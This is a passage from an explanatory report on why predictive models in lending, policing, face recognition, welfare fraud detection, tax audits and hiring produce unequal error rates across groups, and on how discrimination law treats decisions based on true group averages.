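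Suppose that 7% of people with a certain type of credit file default, in both the majority and the minority. A lender that can accept a risk of up to about 9% should lend to all of them. With records of 10,000 majority borrowers, it will estimate their risk at close to 7%. With records of only 100 minority borrowers, there is about a one in six chance that ten or more of them defaulted. The lender would then estimate the risk at 10% or more and refuse every minority applicant with that type of file. Chance can also make a risky group look safe. The problem disappears if the lender pools the records, which is why Hardt assumes that what a model learns about the majority does not carry over to the minority.

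A lender or employer can also have records on many people but know little about each of them. Economists have studied this since the 1970s as part of the theory of statistical discrimination. In this theory, employers don't dislike any group, but they can't observe a candidate's skill directly, so they use group averages to estimate it.

The economist Edmund Phelps proposed an early version in 1972, in which an employer sees only a test score. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the employer's best prediction as

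predicted skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

where γ (gamma) is the reliability of the test, from 0 to 1. If the test is perfect, the group average drops out. If it is worthless, everyone gets the group average.

When a test is noisy, employers can predict a candidate's ability by averaging the score with the mean of the candidate's group, weighting the score by the test's reliability. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes two ways this leads employers to treat equal scores differently. First, the groups may have different averages. If these are 60 and 50, and the reliability is 0.8, two candidates who both score 80 get predictions of 76 and 74. Second, both groups may average 60, but the test may be less reliable for one of them. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a score of 80 leads to a prediction of 76 in the first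 group and 70 in the second. The lower reliability helps low scorers, because a score of 40 leads to a prediction of 44 in the first group and 50 in the second.

Phelps assumed that the test was more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible, because the SAT, an American college admission test, predicted Black students' grades less well than white students'. They also pointed out that strong candidates' losses and weak candidates' gains cancel out, so both groups earn the same on average. People of equal ability would still earn different amounts, but Aigner and Cain considered that inevitable within any group. If employers dislike risk, however, they pay less for workers whose skill is harder to judge, which creates an average gap between the groups. Aigner and Cain still doubted that such models explain most discrimination in the labour market.

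The gains and losses no longer cancel out when an employer hires only the best, as Fang and Moro explain with a 1996 model by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch. Suppose that skill averages 60 in both groups with a standard deviation of 10, and that the employer hires everyone whose predicted skill is above 75. In each group, 6.7% of people have an actual skill above 75, but the share hired is 4.7% if the test's reliability is 0.8 and only 1.7% if it is 0.5. If the employer instead hires everyone with a predicted skill above 45, the group with the noisier test is hired at a slightly higher rate, 98.3% against 95.3%. Poor information about a minority therefore harms its members most when decision-makers reject most people.

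A test that is noisier for one group may also create a difference in base rates between groups. In a 1983 model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz, workers pay for their own training, and employers reward it less when they can't measure the result accurately. Members of the group with the noisier test therefore train less and end up less skilled.

### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this kind of noise among American mortgage applicants, using a sample of 50 million consumers. They assessed applicants whom lenders had refused by whether they later fell behind on their credit cards, car loans or home-equity credit. They measured a credit score's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest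 quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Credit scores are less accurate for minority applicants partly because these applicants more often have thin files, which record only a few loans or a few years. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also more likely to have defaulted before, or never to have had a mortgage, both of which are associated with less accurate scores. These differences explained roughly half of the accuracy gap. The other half was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority applicants' incomes may be more volatile, which would make a first default harder to predict.

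Hardt's explanation does not seem to apply here. If the training data had included too few minority borrowers, giving their records more weight or training a separate model for them should have helped. Blattner and Nelson tried both, and the gap hardly changed. Their training data included more than 80,000 minority applicants, which was apparently enough. The problem Hardt describes could still arise with a small lender or a much smaller minority.

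The noise affects who gets a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the difference in approval rates by up to half, partly because lenders would stop refusing people they could profitably lend to. Thin files also tend to stay thin, since a person who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. Bakker and colleagues add that the problem may start earlier, with missed payments in early adulthood that make later credit hard to get.

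### A target that stands in for something else

A model may also predict the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described a well-known example in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American health providers used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, but it predicted how much their care would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

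Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups are seriously ill. Of these, 80 majority patients cost more than €10,000 a year, but only 50 minority patients do, because minority patients find it harder to see a doctor. If a hospital offers extra care to everyone whose predicted costs exceed €10,000, a model that predicts costs perfectly will select those 80 majority patients and 50 minority patients. The hospital will find no mistakes when it checks the predictions against its bills, but the model will have missed 20% of the seriously ill majority patients and 50% of the seriously ill minority patients. These mistakes are false negatives, as in hiring. Perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, but it doesn't prevent unequal errors here because the model predicts costs rather than illness.

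Mayson makes a similar point about criminal justice in *Bias In, Bias Out*. Most tools that supposedly predict crime actually predict arrests, which she calls a poor proxy. Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other. Then 10% of the first group and 5% of the second are arrested. A model trained on arrests will rate the first group as twice as risky, and later arrests will appear to confirm this. Mayson also cautions against adjusting the scores to correct the disparity, because the true rates of offending are generally unknown.

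Lenders have a better target, since they know which customers repaid. But a general credit score covers all kinds of debt. Bakker and colleagues found that most early delinquencies involved credit cards, student loans and bills for things like phones or medical care, and very few involved mortgages or car loans. A mortgage lender that relies on such a score is partly using unpaid phone bills to predict unpaid mortgages. This stand-in seems fairly good, because Blattner and Nelson found that defaults on other loans were highly correlated with mortgage defaults.

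### Features that mean different things in different groups

A feature can be a good sign in one group and tell a lender little in another. The blog post *why might machine learning be unfair* (2016) reproduces an example by the computer scientist Aaron Roth, in which a lender predicts repayment from SAT scores and the number of credit cards. The minority has lower SAT scores than the majority but is more creditworthy. With made-up figures, and leaving out the credit cards, the example might look like this:

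| SAT score | 900 majority applicants | 100 minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,200 | 540, who all repay | 30, who all repay |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 240, who all default | 40, who all repay |
| Below 1,000 | 120, who all default | 30, who all default |

If the lender has to use the same cutoff for everyone, a cutoff of 1,000 leads to 240 mistakes and a cutoff of 1,200 leads to 40. The lender will presumably choose 1,200, which makes the model 96% accurate. All 40 mistakes are refusals of reliable minority applicants, so the lender turns away 57% of the reliable people in that group. It refuses no reliable majority applicants, although only 60% of the majority repay, compared with 70% of the minority.

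Hardt gives the example of a social network that tries to detect fake names. An unusual name is suspicious among white Americans, but many people have one in ethnic groups whose names are more varied. If such groups make up a tenth of the users, the network could misjudge half of their members and still have an error rate of only 5%.

Removing ethnicity from the data would not help the 40 applicants in the table. The lender could give minority applicants a cutoff of 1,000 only if it knew who they were, and that raises other legal problems.

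Errors can fall unequally because the same information means different things for different groups, but this cause seems to matter little in American mortgage lending. When Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group, the models relied on similar variables in similar ways. Missed payments apparently mean much the same for each group. Names and test scores depend more on a person's background, so there is less reason to expect them to mean the same across groups.

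### Which group gets which mistake

Chouldechova's identity shows that error rates will differ between groups, but not which group will get which kind of error. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) finds that groups that repay less often on average tend to get more wrongful refusals, while groups that repay more often tend to get more loans they will not repay.

Both kinds of mistake made by the lender with the 100 applicants followed this pattern. Seven of the 25 minority applicants would default (28%), compared with 13 of the 75 majority applicants (17%). The lender refused reliable minority applicants more than twice as often as reliable majority applicants. It also gave loans to four of the majority's 13 future defaulters (31%), but to only one of the minority's seven (14%).

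Reich explains this with a model in which each applicant has a true ability to repay, and the lender makes the best estimate it can from financial data. An applicant's expected score is then

(1 − γ) × group average + γ × true ability

where γ is now the share of the differences in ability that the data explain. This looks like Aigner and Cain's formula, but their employer knows which group a candidate belongs to and deliberately takes the average into account. Reich's lender doesn't know the group. The average gets into the score through income, debts and assets, which differ between the groups.

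Suppose two loan applicants both score 60 on true ability to repay, their groups average 50 and 40, and the data explain half of the differences in ability within each group. Their expected scores are 55 and 50, so with a cutoff of 52 the first would typically get a loan and the second would not. The second applicant probably has a lower income, like many others in her group, and the data don't include whatever makes her reliable despite that. If the data explained 90% of the differences, the expected scores would be 59 and 58, both above the cutoff.

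Reich also tested the idea on a US Census survey. She used people's assets, debts and monthly income to predict whether they would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93% of those who had studied beyond high school reported paying, compared with 89% of the others. Although the model had no information about education, at every cutoff it was less likely to rate less-educated people as creditworthy, even among those who went on to pay. The same mechanism can affect ethnic groups if their averages differ.

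Deleting the protected trait therefore does not correct the imbalance. In Reich's model, the financial data already account for the difference between the groups, so the lender's best estimates would be the same with or without the trait. Deleting income and debts as well, because they correlate with ethnicity, could worsen the imbalance. The predictions would become less precise, and imprecise predictions cause the imbalance.

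Reich proves that the lower-average group can escape its disadvantage only if it makes up a larger share of approved applicants than of reliable ones, or if the lender's predictions are more accurate for it than for the other group. The second condition is harder to meet in American mortgage lending because, according to Blattner and Nelson, credit scores there are less accurate for minority applicants. The disadvantage grows as lenders become more selective.

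### What a developer can fix

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) attributes unequal accuracy largely to small or skewed samples, or to outcomes that the available variables cannot predict. More records can fix a small sample. A developer can also replace a flawed target if a better one exists. A hospital, for example, could predict diagnoses or test results instead of costs, but the police have no list of the crimes they failed to detect. If a feature means different things in different groups, the developer can let the model treat the groups differently, as far as the law permits.

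Thin files are harder to fix because a lender can look for other information about an applicant but can't give a 22-year-old a ten-year credit history. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, note that uncertain predictions are concentrated in under-represented groups. Lenders may be unable to remove some of that uncertainty. If minority borrowers do have more volatile incomes, some of their defaults result from events, such as a sudden layoff, that were in nobody's records when they applied.

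Developers cannot control differences in base rates between groups. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 25, 69% of Black Americans have a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report, compared with 31% of white Americans. More than a decade of income data explained only 30% of the racial gap in repayment, and the evidence pointed to childhood environments, which a lender cannot change.

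A better model reduces the harm. Suppose the lender that judged Groups A and B improves its model so that 90% of its refusals are right and it misses only 10% of future defaulters. The false positive rate falls from 40% to 10% in Group A and from 17% to about 4% in Group B, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 23 percentage points to less than six. But as long as PPV and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, the ratio between their false positive rates depends only on the base rates, so a reliable member of Group A is still 2.3 times as likely to be refused as a reliable member of Group B.

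## What has been measured in systems in use

Researchers who study a real system often can't tell whom it misjudged, because nobody learns how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Many studies therefore report only a gap in selection rates. To show a gap in error rates, researchers also need the true outcome. In a few studies they obtained it, for example by using photographs of people whose identity they already knew, or tax audits of randomly chosen people.

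### COMPAS

The best-known measurement comes from Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and checked whether they had faced new criminal charges within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of new charges.

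Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had divided by the wrong totals. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often people with high scores reoffend, and that rate was similar for both groups. Among defendants with a score of 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct, and Chouldechova's identity explains how this is possible when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ.

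ProPublica measured reoffending by new charges, not crimes, so Mayson's objection to arrest data applies here too. In 2019, the economist Matias Barenstein also found that, among people who had not yet had two full years in which to reoffend, ProPublica kept those who had reoffended and left out those who had not. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. It also inflated Northpointe's percentages, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

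In the COMPAS data, researchers can compare both decisions and errors. For some other systems, only one of these comparisons is possible.

| System | Groups | Decisions | Errors | Source of the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Black / white | 59% / 35% scored 5 or more | False positive rate 45% / 23% | New charges |
| UK police face search, at a threshold of 0.8 | Black / white | Not applicable | False positive rate 5.5% / 0.04% | Known identities |
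| Amsterdam welfare checks, first model | Non-Dutch / Dutch | 53% / 35% flagged | False positive rate 44% / 26% | Caseworkers' judgements |
| US audits of tax credit claimants | Black / non-Black | 3.0% / 1.0% audited | Higher for Black claimants | Random audits |
| Hiring games | Black / white | 52.5% / 58.3% recommended | Unknown | None |

### Face recognition

Face recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Testers know who is in their photographs, so they can count both kinds of error.

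In 2019, NIST, the US government's standards institute, found that many face recognition algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. But some algorithms avoided this gap in searches of 1.6 million police photographs, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

NIST still runs these tests. Its *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, compares each algorithm's false positives across 50 groups defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches three in 100,000 pairs of photographs overall, then reports the rates for the algorithm's best and worst groups. Both people in a pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth, so the software cannot tell them apart by those traits.

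False negatives depend heavily on photograph quality. They increase when a dark-skinned person stands in poor light, or when nobody adjusts the camera for someone very tall. False positives occur even with perfect photographs, and one possible cause is training the algorithm on too few faces from a group. Better cameras can therefore narrow the gap in false negatives but will do little about false positives.

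British police forces search custody photographs in the Police National Database with software from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software with photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory added the volunteers' photographs to about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this test database and 3,914 for people who were not. The table shows how often the software returned a wrong person when the person sought was not in the test database, and how often it missed the right person when they were.

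| Threshold | Wrong person, Black | Wrong person, white | Missed, Black | Missed, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.1% | 8.7% |

The size of the gap depends on the threshold and on whether the gap is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At 0.8, the false positive rate is more than 130 times as high for Black people as for white people, a difference of five percentage points. At 0.7, it is about four times as high, but the difference is 39 percentage points. At 0.9, there are no false positives, but the software misses Black people more often than white people. It misses Asian people least often, in 2% of searches.

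The figures for Black people also combine very different results for women and men. At 0.8, the software returned a wrong person in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.4% of searches for Black men. The 9.9% figure comes from only 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

In these searches, the mistake harms someone already in the database, whom the police may treat as a suspect. This person usually belongs to the same group as the person the police are looking for, so the risk to each group also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, if the police searched equally often for all six groups, 37% of the wrong top candidates would be Black women and 4% would be white men. If their searches reflected arrests in England and Wales, the shares would be 9% and 29%. The laboratory concluded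 that whom the police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

The main objection to the test is that the software is old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec released this version in 2020 and has updated it several times since. That is a reason not to generalise the results to newer software, but the police were still using the old version. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly sharp and well lit, unlike many security camera images. The laboratory did not test whether officers would have noticed the false matches.

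Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces knew the system was biased but successfully lobbied to keep using it, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The government has since bought a different algorithm, which it says has no statistically significant bias, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

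Gaps between groups are sometimes small. The laboratory had earlier used the same volunteers to test software from NEC, a Japanese company, and found no statistically significant differences by sex or ethnicity at a threshold of 0.6, Computer Weekly reported. (Each company has its own scale, so NEC's 0.6 is not comparable with Cognitec's.) Live face recognition, in which cameras scan people as they walk past, also makes few mistakes per face. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The ten incorrect alerts are too few to estimate each group's error rate with any precision.

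In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists at least nine known wrongful arrests after false matches, as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. These cases show how much harm a false positive can do, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many searches the police ran. Regulators had better evidence against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system for spotting shoplifters had higher false positive rates in stores that mainly served Black and Asian communities.

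### Welfare fraud

A welfare office that investigates a claimant finds out, more or less, whether its suspicion was right, but it learns much less about the claimants it does not investigate. Some offices have not checked for bias even among the claimants they do investigate. Rotterdam told journalists that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's family benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

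Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses Smart Check, a model that scored new applications for social assistance. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand the applicant's bank statements or visit their home. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, not including ethnicity or sex.

The first version flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Of the applicants who did not need investigating, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But its flags were correct slightly more often for non-Dutch applicants, 67% of the time compared with 60%. The figures imply that caseworkers had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data to need investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. This difference explains the pattern, which COMPAS also showed for the same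 reason.

The measurement's main weakness is that it relies on judgements the city took from past investigations and admitted were open to interpretation. If caseworkers were quicker to find fault with foreigners, some of the cases the model seemed to flag correctly were really false positives.

The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the people it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in their group, rather than by the false positive rate. By this measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city's human caseworkers, by contrast, seemed to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants more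 often.

To correct the model, the developers trained it with more weight on past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigating and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight on the rest. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and everyone else.

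From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the earlier gap, and wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers chose. The city shelved the model that November. A threshold set too low would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants in particular. The trial lasted only three months, so chance may have played a part. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because privacy law required the city to run the journalists' tests on its own computers, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

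Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to select parents for checks when they claimed benefits for staying at home with a sick child. In 2018 a government inspectorate found that the model did not treat people equally, and the agency disputed the analysis. Journalists later obtained the inspectorate's data on about 6,000 claimants whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The agency had picked some of them at random, so the journalists had a sample that did not depend on the model's selections. They found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree more often than others. The agency replied that a check was not a disadvantage, because a human made the decision and everyone who was entitled to the money received it, but this does not address how often each group was wrongly flagged.

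In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department's fairness analysis of February 2024 found that the model wrongly selected people of some ages and nationalities more often than others, with similar disparities by disability and marital status. The department released the analysis only after a freedom of information request, and it blacked out which groups fared worse. It said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination because staff make the final decision. The analysis did not cover ethnicity or sex. The National Audit Office had warned in 2023 that the department's ability to test for such effects was limited, partly because many claimants skip the optional questions about their background.

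The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the most harmful case and one of the hardest to express as an error rate. Until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It read the law so strictly that a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The authority chose which applications to check by hand using a model whose inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in January 2021 the government resigned over the affair.

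The number of victims does not measure how often the model was wrong. The model selected applications, but officials decided who was a fraudster and demanded the money back. Officials also found victims in other ways, for example by investigating everyone who used a particular childcare agency. To reach its finding, the data protection authority only had to establish that nationality was an input, so it did not need error rates by nationality.

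### Tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, chooses most of its audits because it suspects a mistake, but it also audits some taxpayers at random. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combines data on 148 million tax returns for 2014, about 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The random audits show how many taxpayers made mistakes, including those the IRS would not have suspected.

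The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their name and neighbourhood. They checked these estimates against voter records from North Carolina, where most voters state their race. Because the estimates are imperfect, they could only narrow the disparity to a range, with the IRS auditing Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

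That is a gap in selection rates, and it could exist without unequal errors if Black taxpayers underreported more. Most of it arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. By the lower of the two estimates, the IRS audited 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of other claimants. In the random audits, Black claimants tended to have underreported somewhat more.

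Elzayn and colleagues therefore compared claimants who had underreported by similar amounts. At every level of underreporting, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others. This included claimants who had underreported nothing, so Black claimants also had a higher false positive rate. To see how this rate is calculated, suppose that the IRS audits 3% of a group and finds nothing wrong in a fifth of those audits, or 0.6% of the group. If random audits show that half of the group made no mistakes, the false positive rate is 0.6 / 50, or 1.2%.

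Whether Black claimants are audited more or less often than others depends on what the IRS looks for. If it knew how much every EITC claimant had underreported, and audited those who owed the most, it would audit 0.7% of Black claimants and 1.6% of the others. The largest sums involve hidden business income, and the people who hide it are disproportionately not Black. But the main IRS program for these audits looks for wrongly claimed credits, which often involve a child who does not meet the rules. Those rules are complicated, and the random audits found such mistakes in 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of the others'.

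Even if the IRS knew exactly which credits were wrong, it would audit 2.3% of Black claimants and 1.2% of other claimants. This gap of 1.1 percentage points is smaller than the actual gap of 2.0, so the choice of target explains only part of the disparity. Uneven prediction errors may explain another part. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a child qualifies, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father.

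The main objections are that Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate race and that their account of the causes relies on simulated models, because they knew how the IRS selects returns but could not publish the details. They obtained similar results with other methods of estimating race and in other years. Changing the target would also make audits more expensive, since auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. In their simulations, the additional tax detected far exceeded the additional cost.

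The IRS acknowledged the disparity in May 2023 and began to audit fewer EITC claims. It also tested two new selection models but had no results yet when the Treasury's inspector general for tax reviewed the models in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*.

### Hiring

The largest study of hiring algorithms in use, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), can show only a gap in selection rates. It analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose online games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who play like the employees. The applications it doesn't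 recommend, 42% on average, are unlikely to reach a human reviewer.

The company tried to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers inspected seven of the models in a study the company paid for, and confirmed that it had built in a constraint against bias. The company's own researchers had also compared selection rates across all employers and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under American rules. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they combined all the applications. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, well above the 80% threshold below which US regulators start to suspect discrimination.

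But an average across jobs can hide gaps in opposite directions. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs. A model recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the first job, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the second. In total, it recommends half of each group, yet a Black applicant's chance of being recommended for the second job is 60% of a white applicant's. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a similar example from Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, in which a model favours a group for warehouse work and disfavours it for jobs in finance.

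When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found a statistically significant gap below the 80% mark for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, for Asian applicants in 5.3%, and for white applicants in 0.5%. The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the real number is probably higher.

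None of these figures is an error rate, because Bommasani and colleagues did not know how well any applicant would have done the job. They therefore could not tell whether the models rejected able Black applicants more often than able white ones. The models may also have been poor at finding good workers of any ethnicity, because resembling the current staff is only a stand-in for merit. An employer could measure false negatives by hiring a few applicants at random, much as the IRS audits some taxpayers at random, but most employers would not want to.

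The study found that rejections tend to fall on the same people. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. One reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for any application within 330 days. In a simulation with about 940 applicants, each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the company's 495 models, but an applicant who has been rejected ten times cannot find out which ones.

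## Direct discrimination: why being misjudged is not enough

Someone who loses a job or a loan through a wrong prediction can win a direct discrimination claim only if she shows that a protected ground was the reason for the decision. She needs no figures on how the decision affected a group, and in the EU and the UK the other side can rarely justify direct discrimination. She can win even when the statistic behind the decision is correct, but she loses if the reason was something else, however absurd the decision was.

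### A true generalisation about women

In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. Men and women of the same age, seniority and salary received the same monthly pension. Because women live longer on average, their pensions cost more in total, so the department took 14.84% more out of their pay for the pension fund. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII.

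Nobody disputed the statistic, but many women die younger than the average man. These women had taken home less pay for years and would never draw the extra months of pension the deduction was meant to cover. The Court pointed out that Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual", so even a true generalisation about a class doesn't justify disqualifying someone it doesn't fit. For example, if a job requires height, an employer can't reject a tall woman because most women are too short.

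The department argued that without the surcharge, men would subsidise women. The Court replied that group insurance involves many subsidies, since the healthy pay for the sick and unmarried workers pay towards the pensions of married ones. The subsidy here was modest. Suppose every employee had the same salary, and men paid $100 a month and women $114.84. Equal contributions raising the same total would be about $102.47 each, so men would pay 2.5% more and women 11% less.

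The department also said that it had charged for longevity, not sex. But life expectancy depends on many things, and the department had considered only sex. The Court noted that some of the difference between men and women might exist because men smoked more. Finally, the department argued that women as a group received benefits worth what they paid. The Court held that this did not answer a claim that the plan treated each individual woman worse, and that Title VII has no defence based on cost. Life expectancy also differs by race, and the Court could not imagine that Congress had meant to allow lower take-home pay for that reason.

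The claimants in *Manhart* did not have to show that they differed from the average woman. A woman who went on to live to 100 had the same claim as one who died at 66. The Court barred the department from setting contributions by sex, but did not require it to predict correctly how long any employee would live. By the time of the judgment, the department already charged men and women the same, based on the average for the whole workforce, and that average is also wrong about most people.

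The women did not get their old contributions back. The Court thought pension administrators could reasonably have believed such plans were lawful, and it worried that sudden refunds would harm pension funds. Five years later, in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, the US Supreme Court (1983) applied the same principle to employers who collected equal contributions but offered women a smaller monthly pension.

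The generalisation can come from a training tool as well as from an actuary. In *Johnson and Johnson Medical Ltd v Fayokun* (2026), a British Employment Appeal Tribunal case, a manager had used a training company's tool to look up a "Nigerian" working style for an employee who had moved to the UK from Nigeria in 2007. According to the profile, Nigerians were "fluid" about deadlines. The manager said that she only wanted to communicate better, but she had profiled nobody else in the team at the time, and she told the employee that Nigerian traits explained the employee's difficulties with colleagues. The appeal tribunal upheld the finding of direct race discrimination but sent back the question of whether the employee had brought her claim too late, so she may still lose.

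### Insurance premiums in the EU

The EU dealt with a similar problem in a 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women as customers. The directive generally barred insurers from letting a customer's sex affect the premium. But Article 5(2) allowed member states to make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, and every member state did so for at least one type of insurance. A Belgian consumer organisation, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged Belgium's exception for life insurance.

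The case went to the EU's Court of Justice, where an Advocate General gives the judges a non-binding opinion before they decide. Kokott (2010), the Advocate General in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, argued that statistics can help to prove indirect discrimination but cannot justify direct discrimination. In her view, insurers could treat men and women differently only if they were certain of a relevant difference, and an average doesn't provide that certainty. Life expectancy depends on work, diet, smoking and exercise, but insurers used sex as a substitute because it was much easier to record. Kokott compared this to setting health insurance premiums by skin colour because the risk of skin cancer varies with it, which she thought nobody would accept. She also cited the American pension ruling from more than 30 years earlier.

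In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with Kokott's result but gave a narrower reason. It noted that the directive itself treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes and aimed at equal premiums. An exception with no end date worked against that aim, so the Court declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012. It did not adopt Kokott's broader argument that a statistic can never justify treating the sexes differently.

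The ruling also did not stop insurers from using other group averages. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that insurers may continue to use age and disability, which EU law did not regulate in insurance. A careful 19-year-old man who takes out a new car policy may therefore still pay extra for being 19, though no longer for being male. A separate directive lets employers' pension schemes pay men and women different benefits if actuarial data justify it, and the Commission considered that *Test-Achats* did not affect this. American employers have not been allowed to do this since *Norris*.

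### Mistakes with no protected ground

The 200 punctual residents of the late-paying postcode could make almost the same argument as in *Manhart*, that a generalisation true of their neighbours is false of them as individuals. But a postcode isn't a protected ground. Smoking isn't one either, so if the Los Angeles department had charged smokers more, a smoker who lived to 95 would have had no claim under the Act.

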